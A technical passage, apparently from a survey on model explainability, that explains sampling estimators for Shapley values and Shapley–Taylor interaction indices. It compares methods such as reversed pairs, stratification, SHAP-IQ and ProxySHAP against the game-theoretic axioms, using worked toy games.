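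Kolpaczki and colleagues instead measure all players against the same coalition. They draw a size from 0 to n, then a random coalition S of that size, and give each player i the amount v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∖ {i}). Players outside S get what they would add by joining, and members get what the coalition would lose if they left. The estimates are unbiased. In the machine game, the covariance between B's and C's amounts rises from −1 to 2, so the variance of their difference falls from 12 to 6. Each round takes more evaluations than a walk, but after 300 evaluations the standard deviation of the estimated difference is still lower, at 0.29 compared with 0.35 for walks.

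With this improvement, the estimates no longer satisfy efficiency, the requirement that they add up to the total pay. If S is {A}, B and C each get 6 and A gets nothing, a total of 12 for a job that pays 6. The individual estimates are also slightly less accurate for the same number of evaluations. Kolpaczki and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the best method for estimating all the values was not always the best for identifying the top players.

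If players B and C have equal values, a rule that stops sampling only once it ranks one above the other will either run forever or eventually give a wrong answer. *SHAP@k* avoids this by accepting any player whose value is within a chosen tolerance of the true top group.

### Small values need small errors

An error of 0.01 may be negligible in one game and larger than the values themselves in another. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) examine this in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* for *I* contributors who each bring a data set to a common pool. They keep one contributor fixed and increase the number of others.

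A data set of average size makes up roughly one part in k of a pool with k other contributors. Adding it therefore changes the pool's worth by about c/k, where c measures how far its data differ from everyone else's in ways that affect the worth. The Shapley value gives each pool size the weight 1/I, so

φ_i ≈ (c/I) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) ≈ c · log I / I.

Tamine and colleagues prove that the first approximation is off by an amount of order 1/I on average, which becomes negligible beside log I/I as long as c is not zero. For c = 1, the values shrink as follows:

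| Contributors | Approximate value | An error of 0.01, as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.052 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.0075 | 134% |
| 10,000 | 0.00098 | 1,020% |

An estimator's absolute error can therefore shrink to zero as contributors join while its relative error grows. The relative error shrinks to zero only if the absolute error shrinks faster than (log I)/I.

For permutation sampling, Tamine and colleagues show that it is enough for the number of orders to grow faster than I²/log² I, which is about 21,000 for I = 1,000 contributors and 1.2 million for 10,000. But they treat the variance of a marginal contribution as constant in the proof. Under their own assumptions, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/I, because a contribution to a pool of size k is at most of order 1/k and most pools in a random order are large. The number of orders then only has to grow faster than I/log²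 I. This fits their simulation with up to 3,500 contributors, in which the error of permutation sampling fell faster than their reference curve. They too attribute this to the falling variance.

The theory is narrow in scope because it assumes that contributors are independent draws from one population and that the worth depends smoothly on the make-up of the pooled data. It also assumes that the amount of data does not itself affect the worth, although in practice a model trained on more data of the same kind usually does better. The wider lesson is to compare each standard error with its estimate. Covert and Lee's stopping rule does something similar, because its target shrinks along with the gap between the values.

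### Reversed pairs

A simple way to reduce the variance is to follow each random order with its reverse. A player who arrives early in one arrives late in the other, so an unusually high contribution often comes with a low one. D's position makes no difference to the others in the machine game, which leaves three possible pairs:

| Pair of orders | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
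| A, C, B and B, C, A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average over two orders now has a variance of 2 for A, compared with 8/2 = 4 for two independent orders. B's variance falls from 5/2 = 2.5 to 2. In general, a pair's average has variance (σ_i²/2)·(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the player's two contributions. Here ρ is −0.5 for A and −0.2 for B.

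Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing works by splitting a game into two parts:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(N ∖ S)]/2 and v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(N ∖ S)]/2.

The even part gives a coalition and its complement the same worth. Player i's contributions to this part in an order and its reverse therefore cancel, so the even part has no effect on the Shapley value, and averaging the two orders removes its noise completely. The odd part gives i the same contribution in both orders, so the second order adds no information about it. A's variance of 8 consists of 2 from the odd part and 6 from the even part. Averaging a reversed pair leaves a variance of 2, while averaging two independent orders halves the total to 4.

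Pairing improves a player's estimate only if the even part contributes more variance than the odd part. In the game where a coalition is worth 1 if its size is odd and 0 otherwise, the effect of pairing depends on the number of players. With an even number, all the variance comes from the even part, and a single pair of orders gives the exact values. With an odd number, all the variance comes from the odd part, and pairing doubles the variance compared with the same number of independent orders.

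In practice, pairing usually helps a lot. On four data sets, Covert and Lee found that the original KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as a version that pairs each coalition with its complement, or about nine times as many on average. Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing methods based on marginal contributions on six tabular data sets and found reversed pairs the most accurate on all six.

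The two orders in a pair depend on each other, so standard errors must be computed from the pair averages, with each average counted as one observation. Treating the orders as independent would make A's standard error too large by a factor of 1.4 and, in the odd-sized game above, would make every standard error too small by the same factor.

### When one pair is exact

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single reversed pair gives the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two players. This works because, in the unanimity game on {i, j}, whoever arrives second gets the whole worth. Reversing the order gives it to the other player, so averaged over the two orders each gets half, as the Shapley value requires. In the highway game, each road connects two cities, so one pair of orders is enough for any number of cities.

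The machine game has one three-player interaction, with a weight of −6 on {A, B, C}. Averaging over a reversed pair of orderings gives −3 to the first and last players and 0 to the middle one, while the exact share is −2 each. This interaction causes all the variance that remains after pairing.

KernelSHAP with complements has a similar property. For games with interactions between at most two players, Mayer and Wüthrich showed that any n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements give the exact values. Both methods then take 2(n − 1) evaluations besides v(∅) and v(N).

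They differ when the players form groups that do not affect each other, so that v is the sum of one game per group. In any single order, the members of a group together receive exactly the total that their own game produces, because the other players add nothing to it. Mayer and Wüthrich call this additive recovery. If one group has no interaction of more than two players, an order paired with its reverse also gives each of its members the exact value, however complicated the other groups are.

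Paired KernelSHAP does not have this property. In Mayer and Wüthrich's counterexample, players 1 and 2 form a group with a simple two-way interaction, while players 3, 4 and 5 interact in a more complicated way. With 100 random draws and their complements, paired KernelSHAP estimated player 1's value at −0.8593, although the exact value is −0.8153. Only 30 coalitions exist besides the empty and full ones, but random draws repeat some more often than others, and noise from the second group leaks into the first. A single reversed pair gave:

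| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 |
| One reversed pair | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 |

The first two estimates are exact. The others are off by as much as 0.88, yet they add up to the right total of 0.2719.

Orders aren't the better choice in every game. In a ten-player test in which all players interacted, Mayer and Wüthrich found that paired KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions, did better than paired orders for the same number of evaluations. A pair of orders was more accurate than a pair of coalitions, but it took about ten times as many evaluations.

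Reversed pairs keep the same axioms as ordinary shared orders. In games with interactions of at most two players, symmetry holds exactly as well.

### Drawing from every coalition size

A player's contribution often depends strongly on how many others have already joined. Stratified sampling divides the possible coalitions into groups, or strata, by size, samples each group separately, and averages the n group means. Random differences in how often each size is drawn then no longer affect the estimate.

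A always contributes 0 to the empty coalition and 6 to coalitions of size 2 or 3. Its contribution varies only when it joins a single player, where the variance is 8. If each size gets the same number of draws, A's variance per draw falls from 8 to 2, the average of 0, 8, 0 and 0. B's contributions vary at both size 1 and size 2, so its variance falls only from 5 to 4.

The best allocation gives each size a number of draws proportional to the standard deviation of its contributions, which reduces the variances to about 0.5 for A and 2 for B. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues (2017) used this kind of allocation in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* and reported gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case.

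The standard deviations are not known beforehand, so Maleki and colleagues replaced them with a limit on the range of contributions, assuming that a coalition's worth lies between two fixed multiples of its size. The range can then grow with the size k, and their rule makes the number of draws at each size proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3). Most draws therefore go to large coalitions, which is a poor allocation when contributions shrink as the coalition grows. In the data-set model of Tamine and colleagues, pools of 1 to 10 others account for 39% of a contributor's value when there are 1,000 contributors, but a random order produces such a pool only 1% of the time. Stratified sampling always includes these small pools, and Tamine and colleagues prove that its relative error vanishes as the number of contributors grows.

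Separate strata for each player also make it impossible to reuse a whole walk, so the same number of evaluations yields fewer contributions. With 300 evaluations, the standard deviations in the machine game are:

| Design | A | B and C, each | All four | Efficiency | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent orders | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.42 | exact | exact |
| Reversed pairs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | exact | exact |
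| All rotations of each order | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.35 | exact | exact |
| Strata, equal draws per size | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | limit | exact |
| Strata, best allocation | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.35 | limit | limit |

All five designs give null players exactly zero and satisfy symmetry only in the limit. Stratifying breaks efficiency for the same reason that drawing separate orders for each player does. Fitting the allocation of samples to the game breaks linearity, as in other adaptive methods.

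The rotations in the third row avoid both losses. Given the order A, B, C, D, they also use B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C. Each player arrives once in every position, so every coalition size is sampled equally often. The orders are still complete, and all players share them.

Strata become impractical with many players. Each of the n players has n strata, one for each coalition size, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the version they tested needs at least 2n² contributions before it can start. With 107 features that is nearly 23,000, so they left that version out of the tests on their two largest data sets.

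### Spreading the orders out

Reversed pairs are the simplest case of a more general idea, choosing orders that differ from each other as much as possible. Mitchell and colleagues measure the similarity of two orders by how many pairs of players they place the same way round. They then build up a sample with a method called kernel herding. At each step, their program generates 25 random orders and keeps the one least similar to those already chosen. In theory, the error can then shrink in proportion to 1/m rather than 1/√m.

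The second method gives each player a random number and has the players arrive from lowest to highest. Flipping the sign of every number reverses the order. For n players, the method uses n − 1 mutually perpendicular lists of numbers that each add up to zero, along with their opposites, to produce 2(n − 1) orders. Except for an order and its reverse, any two of these orders rank roughly a quarter to three quarters of all pairs of players the same way. The program rotates the lists at random, so each order taken alone is uniformly random and the estimates are unbiased. A third method converts Sobol points, a standard sequence of evenly spread points, into orders.

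With decision-tree models, the perpendicular lists did about as well as reversed pairs for small samples and better for larger ones, on all six data sets. Herding did well with 8 or 10 features but worse than reversed pairs with 90 or 107. Herding's advantage on the unevenness measure, where lower is better, also shrank with more players. For 1,000 orders of 10 players, herding scored 0.013 and reversed pairs 0.027. With 200 players, the scores were 0.026 and 0.027, and choosing the herding orders took four minutes.

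These methods also use complete, shared orders and choose them independently of the game, so symmetry is again the only axiom they break. The deviations depend on how often each member of a group arrives last, so spreading the orders evenly reduces them. Pairing each order with its reverse makes the two members of every two-player group arrive last equally often, and rotations do the same for the full set of players.

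A fourth method, sequential Bayesian quadrature, chooses the orders in a similar way but also gives them unequal weights, which don't have to add up to 1. The estimated credits add up to the right total multiplied by the sum of the weights. With the settings that Mitchell and colleagues used, a single order of four players would get a weight of 0.21, so the credits in the machine game would add up to 1.3 instead of 6.

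Orders that depend on each other also complicate the standard errors. Each set of 2(n − 1) perpendicular orders can count as one observation, like a reversed pair, if the sets are independent. Herding and Sobol points produce one long dependent sequence, so a user has to run them several times with fresh random starts and compare the results.

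## How are Shapley–Taylor interaction indices sampled, and which rules hold?

The Shapley values of the machine game are 4 for A, 1 each for B and C, and 0 for D. These values do not show that A needs an operator, or that either operator can replace the other. An interaction index gives credit to groups of players as well as to single players. The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues does so for groups of up to k players, and is the Shapley value when k = 1. At any sample size, estimates from random orders satisfy all of the index's axioms except symmetry. But the number of orders needed for a given accuracy grows quickly with k, as does the number of evaluations per order.

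### Joint effects

Take two players i and j and a coalition T that contains neither. Their joint effect at T is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is how much i's marginal contribution changes when j is already present. A and B earn nothing separately and 6 together, so their joint effect at the empty coalition is 6. Once A is present, B and C each add 6 alone but only 6 together, so their joint effect at {A} is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6. The players are complements if the joint effect is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

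For a set S of any size, the discrete derivative at T is

δ_S v(T) = Σ_{W ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|W|} · v(T ∪ W).

It measures the joint effect of S that remains after subtracting the effects of its smaller subsets. For a single player, it is the marginal contribution. At the empty coalition, it equals c_S, the weight of S when we write the game as a weighted sum of unanimity games.

### The index and its five axioms

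The number k is usually called the order of the index. Here "order" will only mean an order of arrival, and k is the size limit. The index treats two kinds of sets differently:

- A set S with fewer than k players gets δ_S v(∅), its joint effect when nobody else is present.
- A set S with exactly k players gets the average of δ_S v(P_S(π)) over all orders π, where P_S(π) is the set of players who arrive before every member of S.

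For P_S(π) to be a particular coalition T of t players, these must arrive first and a member of S must come next. This has probability (k/n) / C(n − 1, t), so for sets of size k

I_S = (k/n) · Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, t).

With k = 2, the pair {A, B} in the machine game has weight 1/2 on the empty coalition and 1/6 each on {C}, {D} and {C, D}. The pair's joint effects on these coalitions are 6, 0, 6 and 0, so {A, B} gets 3 + 1 = 4. {A, C} also gets 4, and {B, C} gets −2. Single players get 0 because none of them earns anything alone, and every pair containing D also gets 0. The credits add up to 6. Splitting each pair's credit equally between its members gives the Shapley values, which are (4 + 4)/2 = 4 for A and (4 − 2)/2 = 1 each for B and C. Splitting each set's credit equally among its members gives the Shapley values in every game and for every k.

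Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that only this index satisfies five axioms:

- Linearity: the same as for the Shapley value.
- Dummy: a dummy player gets the same credit as under the Shapley value, and every larger set that includes this player gets zero.
- Symmetry: the strong form called anonymity, in which the credits move with the players' names.
- Efficiency: the credits of all non-empty sets of up to k players sum to v(N) − v(∅).
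- Interaction distribution: in the unanimity game on T, every proper subset of T with fewer than k players gets zero.

The fifth axiom is new. When k = 1, it has no smaller sets to restrict, and the other four axioms already determine the result. For larger k, those four don't determine which sets get the credit for interactions of more than k players. The fifth axiom assigns all of that credit to sets of exactly k players.

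The proof resembles the one for the Shapley value. In the unanimity game on T, every set that contains a player outside T gets zero by the dummy axiom. If T has fewer than k players, its proper subsets get zero by interaction distribution, so T gets 1 by efficiency. If T has t ≥ k players, only its subsets of size k can get credit. Their shares are equal by symmetry and sum to 1 by efficiency, so each gets 1/C(t, k). Linearity extends this to all games.

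### What a single order already gets right

To estimate the index, we draw m random orders π and, for each set S of size k, average δ_S v(P_S(π)) over them. Smaller sets need no sampling because their credits involve only coalitions of fewer than k players, which a program can evaluate once. The estimates are unbiased and consistent for the same reasons as in permutation sampling for single players.

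In the machine game with k = 2, the result of an order depends only on which of A, B and C arrives first:

| First of the three to arrive | AB | AC | BC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |

Every row adds up to 6, for the reason given in Dhamdhere and colleagues' proof of efficiency. The proof starts with one fixed order and the unanimity game on a set T with at least k players. If S includes a player outside T, its discrete derivative is zero, because that player never changes the worth. If S is a subset of T, its derivative at P_S(π) is 1 when all other members of T have already arrived, and 0 otherwise. So the set of the last k members of T to arrive gets the whole worth, and all other sets get nothing. If T has fewer than k players, T gets 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so by linearity the total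 in any game is v(N) − v(∅).

The last k members of T to arrive jointly receive all of T's credit, just as the last member did in the single-player case. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* points out that efficiency therefore holds under any probability distribution over orders. A finite sample of orders is one such distribution, so the sampled estimates also satisfy efficiency.

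Three other axioms also hold exactly. Linearity holds when the same sampled orders are used for every game, as for single players. The dummy axiom holds because a dummy player's joint effect with any other player is zero at every coalition, and the dummy's own credit comes from the empty coalition. Interaction distribution holds because it concerns only sets of fewer than k players, whose credits are exact.

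The remaining rule, symmetry, can fail in a sample. B and C are interchangeable, so AB and AC should get equal credit, but an order in which B precedes A and C gives AB 6 and AC 0. After 100 orders, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.49. By the uniqueness theorem, any inexact sample must break symmetry, as with single players.

The size of the error depends on the larger interactions. If q_S(T) is the share of sampled orders in which S forms the last k members of T, then

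Î_S − I_S = Σ_{T ⊋ S} c_T · [ q_S(T) − 1/C(t, k) ].

If no interaction involves more than k players, every term is zero and one order gives the exact index. In the highway game, where each road connects two cities, one order is enough for k = 2, while getting the exact Shapley values took an order and its reverse. In the machine game, all the error comes from the weight of −6 on {A, B, C}.

### How the cost grows with k

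Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, knew of no theoretical analysis of permutation sampling for interaction indices. For the Shapley–Taylor index, Hoeffding's inequality supplies one. A discrete derivative for k players combines 2^k worths, half of them with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. If all worths lie between 0 and 1, it lies between −2^(k−1) and 2^(k−1), a range of 2^k. To bring the error for one set below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

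m ≥ 4^k · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Raising the size limit by one player therefore quadruples the number of orders. A union bound over all sets of size k replaces 2/δ with 2·C(n, k)/δ.

Each order also takes more evaluations. The pseudocode that Fumagalli and colleagues give for this method charges 2^k evaluations for each of the C(n, k) sets. But many sets use the same coalitions. Every coalition in the calculation consists of the first few arrivals plus at most k − 1 later ones. Counting these gives

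1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)

distinct coalitions, exactly as many as there are coalitions of up to k players. The full coalition and all coalitions of fewer than k players appear in every order, so after the first order each new one takes at most C(n, k) − 1 evaluations. With k = 1, this is the n − 1 of an ordinary walk.

For 50 players, worths between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee for all sets takes:

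| k | Sets of size k | Orders | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,521 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 8,640 | 11 million |
| 3 | 19,600 | 43,431 | 850 million |
| 4 | 230,300 | 205,000 | 47 billion |

These are worst-case figures. If adding a player never lowers the worth, a pair's joint effect is the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, so its range is 2 instead of 4 and a quarter as many orders are enough. An error of 0.1 is still large, because when 1,225 pairs share a total of at most 1, most of their credits are probably far smaller.

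### Other ways to credit groups

The Shapley–Taylor index has two main alternatives. The older Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens extended to groups of any size in 1999, does not satisfy efficiency. It replaces efficiency and interaction distribution with a recursive axiom, which requires the interaction of i and j to equal i's Shapley value when j is always present minus i's Shapley value when j is always absent. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead extends the least-squares property of the Shapley value. Its Faithful Shapley index chooses credits for sets of up to k players so that the credits of the sets inside each coalition add up as closely as possible to that coalition's worth. The fit uses the same coalition weights as KernelSHAP and must be exact for ∅ and N. If no interaction involves more than k players, the index reproduces every worth exactly,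 as *TT-FSI* (2026) notes.

For sets of size k, all three indices average the same discrete derivatives with different weights. Suppose each player arrives at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1. The Shapley–Taylor index evaluates the joint effect of a set S when its first member arrives, and that arrival time x has density k(1 − x)^(k−1). The same expression appears in the remainder term of a Taylor series, which gives the index its name. The Shapley interaction index weights all times equally. The Faithful Shapley index weights them in proportion to x^(k−1)(1 − x)^(k−1), which is highest at x = 1/2. The Shapley–Taylor index therefore gives small coalitions more influence than the other two do.

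In the machine game with k = 2, the results are:

| Index | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| Faithful Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 6 |

The Shapley interaction index gives single players their full Shapley values, which already add up to 6, and then adds the credits for pairs to that total. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values correct this by moving credit between sets of different sizes. They match the Faithful Shapley index in the machine game, but not in general. They differ most clearly from the Shapley–Taylor index in a pure interaction of four players worth 1, with k = 3. According to the coefficients in *InstaSHAP* (2025), n-Shapley values give each group of three 1/2 and each pair −1/6. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each group of three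 1/4 and each pair 0.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to such negative credits. In their example, three features each add 1, and all three together add a further c. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, and subtracting half of each pair's credit from its members' Shapley values leaves 1 − c/6 per feature, which is negative for large c. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but then the credits do not add up to the total.)

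They also consider majority voting with three voters, where no voter can win alone. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero. This is a reasonable average, since two voters complement each other when the third is absent and are substitutes when the third is present. The Faithful Shapley index also gives each pair zero, and it gives each voter 1/3. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each voter zero.

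Tsai and colleagues argue that Shapley–Taylor credits for small sets are uninformative because they ignore all larger coalitions. Suppose 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 and friction within each pair subtracts 0.1, so the full team earns 5.5. Nobody earns anything alone, so the Shapley–Taylor index gives each person 0 and each pair 0.1, which makes people who get in each other's way look like complements. The Faithful Shapley index gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair. If the friction is 0.2, the full team earns nothing and every Shapley–Taylor credit is zero, although teams of 2 to 10 people all earn something. The index evaluates small sets only at the empty coalition, which frees their credits from sampling error but is also its main weakness as a description of the game.

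The indices also differ in how easy they are to sample. In a random order, the Shapley interaction index can only be updated for sets whose members arrive one directly after another. With 20 players, that is 19 of the 190 pairs. The Faithful Shapley index has a regression estimator like KernelSHAP. Tsai and colleagues measured how many evaluations each index needed before the mean squared error per pair fell below 0.001:

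| Index and estimator | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful Shapley, regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor, random orders | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction, random orders | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Each method estimates a different quantity, so differences in their results may come from the index, the estimator or both. The regression also used a penalty that favours few non-zero credits, which helps when most pairs hardly interact.

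### Sampling coalitions with SHAP-IQ

SHAP-IQ, which for single players is the same as unbiased KernelSHAP, can estimate any index that is a weighted average of discrete derivatives. Fumagalli and colleagues rearranged the average so that each coalition's worth appears once, with a weight that depends on how many members of S the coalition includes. For the Shapley–Taylor index and sets of size k,

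I_S = Σ_T v₀(T) · (−1)^{k − |T ∩ S|} · (k/n) / C(n − 1, |T∖S|),

where v₀(T) = v(T) − v(∅) and T runs over all coalitions. SHAP-IQ evaluates the smallest and largest coalitions exactly. It samples the rest, dividing each term by the probability of drawing that coalition. One evaluation then updates every set. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the estimates are unbiased and consistent, and the spread of the sampled terms gives standard errors.

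They also proved that the estimates keep efficiency for the Shapley–Taylor index. This follows from a property they call s-efficiency, which means that the weights of any coalition with between k and n − k players sum to zero over all sets of size k. Sampling such a coalition can therefore only move credit between sets, without changing the total. For efficiency to hold, the program must evaluate all coalitions with fewer than k or more than n − k players exactly, so a very small budget is not enough.

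The sampled estimates can break the dummy axiom. In the machine game with k = 2, the coalitions of sizes 1, 3 and 4 together contribute 2 to each of AB, AC and AD and nothing to the other pairs. If the program then draws {A, B} from the six coalitions of size 2, that draw adds 18 to AB and 6 to CD and subtracts 6 from each of the other four pairs. The estimates are 20 for AB, −4 for AC and AD, −6 for BC and BD, and 6 for CD. They add up to 6, but all three pairs with the null player D get nonzero credit. These errors average to zero over the six possible draws, because the worths of {A, B} and {A, C} offset each other in some pairs and balance the initial 2 in others.

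The Faithful Shapley index is not s-efficient. With four players and k = 2, the weights of a two-player coalition over all six pairs sum to −0.2, so a draw of {A, B}, worth 6 and with probability 1/6, shifts the pairs' total by −7.2. Efficiency can still hold if a program estimates the credits of single players from the same draws. The closed formula of Tsai and colleagues makes those credits weighted sums of worths too, and there the weights of {A, B} sum to +0.2, so the two shifts cancel. SHAP-IQ estimates only the credits of size k for this index, because nobody has expressed the credits of smaller groups simply in terms of discrete derivatives.

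Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on a language model that rates film reviews of 14 words, an image classifier with 14 image regions, and synthetic games with 30 players. On the language model with k = 3, SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than permutation sampling for the Shapley–Taylor and Shapley interaction indices, but regression was more accurate than SHAP-IQ for the Faithful Shapley index. On the synthetic games with k = 2, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than both permutation sampling and regression.

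The comparison with permutation sampling was probably too favourable. With 14 players and k = 3, the pseudocode charges 2,912 evaluations per order, although a new order needs at most 363 new ones. With a budget of 8,192 evaluations, a program can process 2 orders without reusing coalitions and 22 with reuse. The machine game shows how much this matters. The table gives standard deviations for k = 2 after 300 evaluations, leaving out the coalitions that a method evaluates only once at the start:

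| Estimator | AB and AC, each | BC | Pairs with D | All six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders, no reuse | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Random orders, with reuse | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.71 |

With many players, SHAP-IQ has a better worst-case guarantee than sampling random orders. For a fixed k and K evaluations, the variance bound for random orders grows as n^k/K, because each order takes about C(n, k) evaluations. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, proved a bound of order n^(k−1)/K for SHAP-IQ's estimates of the Shapley interaction index when k is at least 2 and all coalition sizes are equally likely. The same calculation with the Shapley–Taylor weights gives the same rate.

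### Newer estimators

SVARM-IQ, from 2024, extends stratified SVARM to groups. For each set S, it sorts coalitions into strata by which members of S they contain and how many other players they contain, then splits each discrete derivative into the average worths of these strata. Each sampled coalition belongs to one stratum for every S, so a single evaluation updates the estimates for all sets. The estimates are unbiased when each stratum that isn't computed exactly gets one warm-up draw. In tests on an image classifier with 14 regions, Kolpaczki and colleagues found SVARM-IQ more accurate than SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling for the Shapley–Taylor index.

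Its estimates satisfy neither efficiency nor the dummy axiom at a finite sample size. In the machine game, one stratum for the pair {B, D} contains {A, B}, worth 6, and {B, C}, worth 0. If the program has drawn only one of them, BD gets −1 or 1 instead of 0. The errors of other pairs need not offset this error, because their strata have different draws.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) brought regression to the Shapley interaction index. Thies and colleagues went further with ProxySHAP, which works in three steps:

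1. Sample coalitions and train an ensemble of decision trees to predict their worths.
2. Calculate the interaction index of the trees exactly, which takes polynomial time.
3. Optionally, estimate the index of the remaining errors with SHAP-IQ's method and add it.

On 54 data sets, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors, often by more than a factor of ten, than SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ, permutation sampling and ProxySPEX, an earlier tree-based method from 2025. Many of the explained models were tree ensembles, which may favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP's errors were also generally lower on image, language and graph models. The tests measured only Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, but the method also covers Shapley–Taylor indices because they too are fixed weighted sums of the unanimity weights c_T.

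Without the third step, the correction, the estimates need not converge to the game's index, because the trees may never match the game exactly. The correction makes the estimates consistent but adds noise. Thies and colleagues recommend it for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of evaluations is far above n^(k−1). In some larger games it made the results worse.

ProxySHAP also satisfies fewer of the axioms. Training trees is not a linear operation, so linearity fails even with shared draws. Without the correction, the credits add up to the trees' prediction for N minus their prediction for ∅, which may differ from the true total. A null player gets zero if no tree uses it, but in a small sample a tree may use it because of a chance correlation.

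The table below shows which axioms hold for the three estimators that are linear in the worths. It assumes that all games share the same draws and that the program evaluates every coalition smaller than k. For SHAP-IQ, it also assumes that the program evaluates every coalition larger than n − k.

| Shapley–Taylor estimator, k ≥ 2 | Efficiency | Symmetry | Linearity | Dummy | Interaction distribution |
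|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | exact | limit | exact | exact | exact |
| SHAP-IQ | exact | limit | exact | limit | exact |
| SVARM-IQ | limit | limit | exact | limit | exact |

### Choosing features first

Dhamdhere and colleagues suggested sampling orders but did not do so in their own experiments. Their sentiment and question-answering models had too many words for the exact formula, so they used another attribution method, Integrated Gradients, to pick out a few influential words and then calculated the exact index for those words alone. The results look sensible. For instance, in a review with the phrase "won't be disappointed", the negation produced an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in the model's score.

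More sampling cannot correct this shortcut's error, because the shortcut gives the exact index of a smaller game. That game depends on how the omitted words are treated. Suppose we drop C from the machine game. If C counts as absent, AB gets 6. If C counts as present, A earns 6 alone and AB gets 0. Neither is the correct value of 4, however many orders of A, B and D we sample.

The selection can also miss the interactions it is meant to find. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention ranking words by Shapley value as an alternative to Integrated Gradients. That ranking would put a word last if it adds 1 together with a second word and subtracts 1 together with a third, because its Shapley value is zero.

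## When does more sampling not lead to the Shapley value?

Estimates converge to the Shapley value only if the estimator gives coalitions the right weights in the limit and evaluates the intended game. If either condition fails, more sampling removes the random error but leaves a fixed error. Standard errors measure only how much the draws vary, so they shrink to zero even when the estimates converge to the wrong number.

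The weights are easiest to check by coalition size. Let μ_{i,s} be player i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of s other players. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight:

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_{s=0}^{n−1} μ_{i,s}.

In the machine game, A's averages for sizes 0 to 3 are 0, 4, 6 and 6, and B's are 0, 2, 2 and 0. The mean of each player's four averages is that player's Shapley value, 4 for A and 1 for B. An estimator whose weights A_s are not all 1/n converges to a different semivalue, Σ A_s · μ_{i,s}. Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency among semivalues, so in some games this estimator's credits add up to the wrong total, however large the sample.

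### Owen sampling on a fixed grid

Suppose again that each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If i arrives at time t, each of the others is already there with probability t. Let e_i(t) be i's expected marginal contribution at that moment. Averaging over all arrival times gives the Shapley value:

φ_i = ∫₀¹ e_i(t) dt.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen published this formula in 1972. In *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, Okhrati and Lipani (2020) turned it into an estimator called Owen sampling. It takes the evenly spaced times 0, 1/Q, 2/Q, …, 1, draws M random coalitions at each, and averages the marginal contributions. If M grows while Q stays fixed, the estimate converges to the average of e_i over the grid, which generally differs from the integral.

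In the unanimity game on three players, a player contributes 1 if both others are present, so e_i(t) = t² and the integral is 1/3. On the grid 0, 1/2, 1, the function is 0, 1/4 and 1. The plain average of these numbers is 0.417. The trapezoid rule, which counts the two end points half as much as the others, gives 0.375. The table shows the limits for this game and two others as M grows:

| Rule on the grid 0, 1/2, 1 | Unanimity, each player | Majority vote of three, each voter | Machine game, A | Machine game, B |
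|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.417 | 0.167 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Trapezoid rule | 0.375 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
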